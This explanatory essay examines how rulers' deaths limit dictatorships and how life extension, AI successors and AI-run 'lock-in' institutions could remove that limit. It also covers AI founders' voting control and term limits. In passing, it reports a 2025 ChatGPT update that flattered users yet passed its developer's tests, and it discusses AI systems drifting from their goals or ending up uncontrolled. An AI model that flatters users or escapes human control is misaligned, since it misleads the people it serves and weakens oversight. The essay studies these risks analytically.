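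A fairer test compares the year after a death with the years that follow it. Of the regimes that got through the first year, 76/87, or about 87 percent, were still in power four years later. That is a loss of about 3.3 percent a year, compared with 13 percent in the first year. So a ruler's death seems to roughly quadruple the risk that a regime will fall in the following year, but most regimes survive it. On these figures, democracy followed within a year in only about 0.13 × 0.30 = 4 percent of cases, or three of the 79.

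Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think the inner circle explains why a dictator's death usually causes little upheaval. The people around a dying ruler have chosen to support him, and they keep their privileges only if they agree on a successor. They find it harder to agree where no strong party, army or royal family can settle the succession. Highly personal dictatorships collapsed after 22 percent of rulers' deaths, compared with 6 percent for dictatorships with stronger institutions.

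### The same regime with different policies

A regime can survive its ruler's death and still change its policies substantially. Islam Karimov ruled Uzbekistan from independence until he died in September 2016. His prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, took over smoothly, although the constitution gave the post to the chairman of the Senate. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz used this succession as their example of continuity. A year after Karimov's death, Mirziyoyev's government floated the currency, and it then wound down forced labour in the cotton harvest.

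The most important cases are the Soviet Union and China. Communist parties still ruled both countries after Stalin died in 1953 and Mao in 1976, so by the definition above both regimes survived. Yet the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to open the economy. In extracts from a book chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan concludes that succession decides how long totalitarian rule lasts. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarizes his argument that such regimes have ended in military defeat or softened when a new leader took over.

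In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan suggests that the founders' successors tend to be milder partly because revolutions bring risk-taking true believers to power, whereas a stable regime attracts cautious careerists. Totalitarian rulers could try to train more faithful heirs, but they face a dilemma while freer and richer countries exist. Officials who never see the outside world fall behind its technology, and those who do see it may lose their faith.

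North Korea is a counterexample. Kim Il-sung died in 1994 and his son in 2011, and the third Kim still runs much the same system. *A Hard Act to Follow* (Torigian, 2023) attributes the victories of Nikita Khrushchev and Deng largely to intrigue and support from the security services, rather than to the merits of reform. A ruler's death made change possible in the Soviet Union and China but did not determine its direction, since other contenders might have won by the same means and governed differently.

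The best evidence that individual rulers matter comes from the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken. In a 2005 study, they examined 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy. Economic growth changed after these deaths by more than chance would explain. The effect was strongest in autocracies, especially those with few constraints on the leader. The study shows that replacing an autocrat can change growth, but growth may get worse as well as better.

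In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied 181 authoritarian leaders, excluding monarchs, who were in power between 1992 and 2019. Repression usually fell in the five years after a leader's exit, especially if the leader had ruled for 20 years or more. But democracy followed the exit of only 24 percent of these long-serving rulers, compared with 48 percent of the others. The figure was 8 percent for rulers aged 65 or over who had also concentrated power in their own hands. Caplan's examples fit this pattern, since both countries became less brutal without becoming democratic.

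### Supporters who expect the ruler to die

A ruler may be in more danger in the months before his death than his regime is when he dies. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2018) starts from the idea that supporters are loyal because they expect later rewards, which a dead ruler cannot provide.

Suppose a dictator relies on 100 supporters from a pool of 10,000 eligible people. In their model, someone who helps a rival take power has only a 100/10,000 = 1 percent chance of a lasting place in the new inner circle, because the new ruler can pick anyone from the pool. A supporter who stays loyal keeps the place with probability

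*h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.01

where *h* is the chance that the present ruler lives through the next period. With a healthy ruler and an *h* of 0.98, that comes to 98 percent. If the ruler falls ill and *h* drops to 0.4, it comes to 41 percent. Loyalty is then worth much less, so a rival can win supporters over with a smaller offer.

To test whether supporters abandon leaders they expect to die soon, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used obituaries to identify what leaders had died of, then compared their health with how they lost office. Leaders in the last year of a fatal chronic illness were nearly four times as likely as healthy ones to lose power to domestic opponents. Leaders close to another kind of natural death, which supporters were less likely to foresee, were about 2.5 times as likely as healthy ones to lose power this way. Sick leaders did not seem to fall because they governed badly, since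 economies grew about 2 percentage points faster in the year a chronically ill leader died. The researchers could not observe who knew about an illness, so the link to supporters' expectations is an inference.

This helps explain why deaths in office seem to cause so little upheaval. Rulers whose supporters deserted them had already lost power, so those who died in office were the ones who had kept their inner circle together or hidden their illness.

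It also means that a ruler who stopped ageing would gain more than extra years, because his supporters would have no approaching death to prepare for and *h* would stay high. But an ambitious deputy who now waits for the ruler to die would have no reason to wait, and might try to take power sooner.

### How long rulers would last without ageing

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, used databases of political leaders to estimate how much longer dictators would rule if they didn't age. He modelled how authoritarian rulers' risk of losing power varies with age, then removed the effect of age. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, that ageless dictators would stay in power for four more years on average, on top of about 12. Most dictators are ousted by the people around them long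 before old age would end their rule. Caplan disagrees, at least about the worst case, and puts the chance that an unageing Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80 percent.

Both could be right, because an average reveals little about the few who last longest. Death in office is rare among leaders in general, at about 7 percent in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's data. But it is the most common way for authoritarian rulers to leave power after 20 years or more, so ageing matters most for the rulers whom little else removes. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz put the share at 31 percent for all these long-serving rulers, and at 50 percent for those aged 65 or over with highly personal power.

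A rough calculation shows that reign lengths can be distributed very differently around the same average. Suppose the average reign without ageing is 16 years, Sandberg's figure. If the risk of losing power is the same every year, the share of rulers still in office after *t* years is e^(−*t*/16). But Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that for the most autocratic rulers the risk falls steeply with time in office, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the years served. With the same 16-year average, the share is then e^(−√(*t*/8)).

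| Without ageing, average reign of 16 years | Constant risk | Falling risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers still in power after 20 years | 29% | 21% |
| After 50 years | 4% | 8% |
| After 100 years | 0.2% | 3% |
| Chance that Stalin, 26 years in power by 1953, still ruled in 2018 | 2% | 21% |
| Dictatorships whose current ruler has served over 100 years, in the long run | 0.2% | 13% |

The figure in the last row is much higher than in the third because a ruler who lasts for centuries holds a country for all that time, while short-lived rulers replace one another elsewhere. With about 55 dictatorships, 13 percent would be about seven countries.

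These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast, because they extend a pattern from ordinary reigns to reigns lasting centuries, which nobody has observed. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith looked separately at coups and revolutions and found that in the most autocratic systems the risk of them hardly falls the longer a ruler stays in power, which would shorten the longest reigns. Still, the calculation shows that Sandberg's four years are poor evidence against the danger of a few near-permanent rulers. His own remark that the risk falls once a dictator has got rid of his competitors supports the same conclusion.

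### Institutions that keep a fixed goal

Stopping ageing would not protect a ruler from assassins or his own guards, but a goal written into AI systems could survive an attack by either. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. The paper says much less about how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

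Their argument begins with how to preserve the founders' goals. Written constitutions leave gaps, and founders can't explain how to fill them after they die. A stored AI system that had learned their views in detail could answer new questions. Keeping several copies protects the system's data from damage. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 percent chance of corruption, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 times, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. Keeping copies on different continents guards against fires and earthquakes.

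The AI systems must then pursue the goal they are given, which is the alignment problem. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that nobody has solved it. They think a dominant institution would face an easier version, because systems of human ability would be enough and, without rivals, it could spend decades testing them. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the institution becomes dominant before it has systems it can trust. The 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users passed its developer's tests, and a founder with a goal meant to last for centuries would need far better tests.

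Even a loyal system might drift as it learned about a changing world. To prevent this, the institution could restart the original version whenever a hard case came up, brief several copies in different ways and compare their answers. William MacAskill likens this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. But the original version would know nothing of the intervening centuries, and whoever briefed it could influence the answer. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests letting the copies help decide how to brief one another. If some argument still caused trouble, the institution could keep its systems from encountering it, or even halt all philosophy and new technology.

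Finally, there must be no outside power strong enough to interfere. The paper assumes an institution with uncontested economic and military dominance, which could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them building a rival. One country could automate its own government without ruling the world, but it would remain open to invasion and to Caplan's problem of officials who compare their lives with those of people abroad. AI officials, however, might not envy foreigners' living standards.

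The paper makes a stronger case that goals could be stored and a dominant institution defended than that AI systems could be aligned with those goals and kept from drifting away from them. If alignment failed, according to the paper, rule by AI systems that nobody controls would be more likely than a return to ordinary succession.

A system that kept one ruler's instructions in force for 50 years after his death would already stop new generations from changing much. Storing the instructions and preventing drift would be far easier over 50 years than over millions. The system would still need to control the police and the army, which is possible only if AI can replace the human staff on whom rulers now depend.

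### Longer lives and designed successors

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill, who called death a "natural brake", describes several ways AI could remove that brake. Faster medical research could slow or stop ageing. A ruler could also train an AI system to imitate him closely, or have his mind copied into a computer if that ever becomes possible. MacAskill imagines Stalin doing this in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

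Some powerful people are interested in living longer. In September 2025 a live microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping talking about organ transplants and living to 150. MIT Technology Review reported in 2023 that Sam Altman had put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company that hopes to add ten healthy years to human life. But no large trial has yet found a treatment that slows human ageing, and today's rulers, such as Xi at 73 and Putin at 74, may not have time to wait for one.

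Rulers who did die could choose successors who agreed with them. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems, whose preferences their makers can set, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose some of their children's preferences too. A dictator would then need no secret police, because the population would sincerely support him. Even without a dictator, each generation might build its own moral views into the next. Newcomers would keep arriving, but without bringing what Mannheim called "fresh contact". Such control would require setting preferences more precisely than anyone has yet managed with AI systems, let alone with children.

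Rulers need not have all of this technology at the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for the next 20, then for another 40, and so on. If every stage carries a 10 percent chance of failure, the government has a 48 percent chance of completing seven stages, or 1,270 years, but it will fail eventually. If the chance of failure starts at 10 percent and halves at each stage, the government has about an 81 percent chance of never falling. Permanent rule therefore requires each stage to be safer than the one before, even though it lasts twice as long. MacAskill gives reasons why that might happen, such as better forecasting and the end of disruptive inventions, but no past government has come close to it.

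### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson doubts most of this. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022) replies to an earlier book by MacAskill, but its objections also apply to the essay. Hanson argues that being immortal does not put anyone in charge, since it is easy to imagine many immortals competing. He also argues that immortality does not keep values fixed, because firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan and their values still change a great deal. Software does not die either, but it stops working well as everything around it changes.

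Hanson concludes that MacAskill's argument requires a single power that both keeps its values and takes over the world. He thinks only a sudden leap in one AI system's abilities could produce such a power, and he considers that leap unlikely. He also warns that a central authority strong enough to limit competition between countries while humanity reflects on its values could cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

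*AGI and Lock-in* answers the point about values by arguing that firms and nations change largely because their members do, and that an institution that restarts its original AI staff lacks that source of change. The point about software is harder to dismiss, because a system must learn to handle a changing world well, but learning may cause it to drift. An institution can avoid this problem only by stopping the world from changing too, which requires the dominance that Hanson thinks improbable.

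His objections are weaker over shorter periods. Even without a sudden leap in AI, a government might keep its values for 60 years in one country, and for people living there, generational turnover would no longer be a limit.

### Founders who may outlast the officials

Even without new medicine, AI owners can outlast most of the people who might restrain them, because many are young and some can't be voted out. The table gives their ages in December 2026. The third column shows the years until they turn 87, which is about how long American men in the richest 1 percent who reach 40 can expect to live, according to a 2016 study led by the economist Raj Chetty. The voting shares for Meta and Google come from 2025 company filings.

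| Owner | Age | Years until 87 | Basis of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 42 | 45 | About 61% of shareholder votes |
| Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google | 53 | 34 | Together, just over half of the votes |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 55 | 32 | Most of the votes in SpaceX, which took over xAI in 2026 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 41 | 46 | Chief executive, whom the board can dismiss |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 43 | 44 | Chief executive; a trust can elect most of the board |

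A rapid shift of power might take five years. In that time, an American man of 42 has about a 2 percent chance of dying, and a man of 55 has about a 5 percent chance. At the rates worked out earlier, more than a third of the House of Representatives and about a sixth of a life-tenured court would be replaced over the same five years. Over 45 years, a court with a vacancy every three years would get 15 new judges, and new voters would make up about two-thirds of the electorate, while Zuckerberg could hold his votes the whole time.

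Owners can lose power in other ways. Page and Brin gave up their management posts in 2019, though they kept their votes. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. He had no shares, and his position depended on researchers whom the company could not replace. He still had none when the company restructured in October 2025 and gave a non-profit foundation the power to appoint the board. If AI systems did the researchers' work, a walkout would do less harm to the company, so a chief executive without votes would be easier to remove and one with a majority of the votes would be harder to pressure.

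Another difference between the companies is that a founder's death limits control at Google in a way that it may not at Meta. Meta has told investors that when Zuckerberg dies, his shares will pass to whomever he has chosen. When Google went public in 2004, it said that a founder's ten-vote shares would become one-vote shares at his death, except that he could leave his votes to the other founder for nine months. Under those terms, the heirs of Page and Brin would inherit great wealth but only about a tenth of the founders' votes.

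### Whether heirs would lose control

Families often lose control of companies because the heirs run them badly. In 2007 the economist Morten Bennedsen and colleagues compared Danish family firms where the departing chief's first child was a son with those where it was a daughter, since sons were more likely to take over. Appointing a relative cut the firm's operating return on assets by at least 4 percentage points. An AI system that managed the company well would remove much of this disadvantage, so even lazy or foolish heirs could keep what they had.

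AI would do less to stop estate tax and division among heirs from weakening a family's control. Suppose Zuckerberg's heirs had to sell 40 percent of his shares to pay American estate tax, and the buyers received ordinary one-vote shares. The family's share of the votes would fall from 61 percent to about 47 percent. If three children then split the remaining shares equally and disagreed, each would have about 16 percent of the votes. Owners can avoid much of this with trusts and charitable gifts. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, have pledged to give away 99 percent of their Meta shares during their lives, largely through an organisation they control.

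A trust or foundation still faces the problem of succession, because its trustees also die and their successors may have different aims. Henry Ford's family set up the Ford Foundation in 1936. His grandson Henry Ford II resigned from its board four decades later, complaining that its staff had little regard for the capitalism that had funded it. An AI system that advised the trustees, or did all their work, could keep applying the founder's instructions long after everyone who knew the founder had died. *AGI and Lock-in* describes this kind of preservation under a world government, but a single fortune wouldn't need one because the courts would protect its property.

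An AI trustee that carried out a dead owner's instructions would need lasting alignment and a legal system that allowed it. Trustees must currently be people or companies, and judges can replace them. Many legal systems also limit how long a private trust may run, though several American states have abolished that limit. If the arrangement worked, the heirs might stay rich without being in control. A daughter who wanted to use the family's votes to support regulation could find that the AI had been instructed to vote against it.

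### Limits on terms and on votes

Sandberg proposes term limits for a world without ageing, and not only for politicians. He suggests that nobody should hold the same job for more than a century. Political leaders have a mixed record of obeying term limits. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite research by Kristin McKie which found that about a third of leaders who reached the end of their final term between 1975 and 2018 tried to stay on, and about half of those failed. The limits therefore held in roughly five cases out of six. But they failed in the cases that mattered most: of 13 authoritarian rulers who extended their terms between 1992 and 2009, 12 stayed for at least another decade or died in office.

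For AI owners, the closest equivalent is a rule that ends a founder's extra votes after a fixed time or at death. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents American pension funds and other large shareholders, wants companies to end these extra votes within seven years of going public. That would take effect much sooner than Google's rule, but founders who already control their companies have little reason to agree. Most of Meta's outside shareholders have repeatedly voted for equal votes per share, and Zuckerberg's own votes have defeated the proposal each time. Legislators could impose a limit on every company, but the law would face the usual delays. Such a limit would also leave each company as powerful as before, under different owners.

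Limits on AI-run institutions would have to work differently, since AI systems don't die or retire. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest making an institution stable against everything except sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic votes. A legislature could, for instance, let an AI system administer a benefit for only five years at a time unless elected members renewed its mandate. This would give newly elected members a regular chance to change the arrangement, provided the ministry still had people who could do the work if the members refused to renew it.

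A country can impose such limits on itself but not on its rivals, which is an argument for some form of world authority. Caplan considers that the most dangerous remedy, because foreign competitors have worn totalitarian states down. On Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand, though he admits the number is a guess. His reasoning agrees with Hanson's warning about central powers. It also gives some support to keeping several independent countries and AI companies, even if that makes it harder to agree on common safety rules. If rivals remained, a government that had solved its succession problem could still lose a war or see its people leave for a better place to live.
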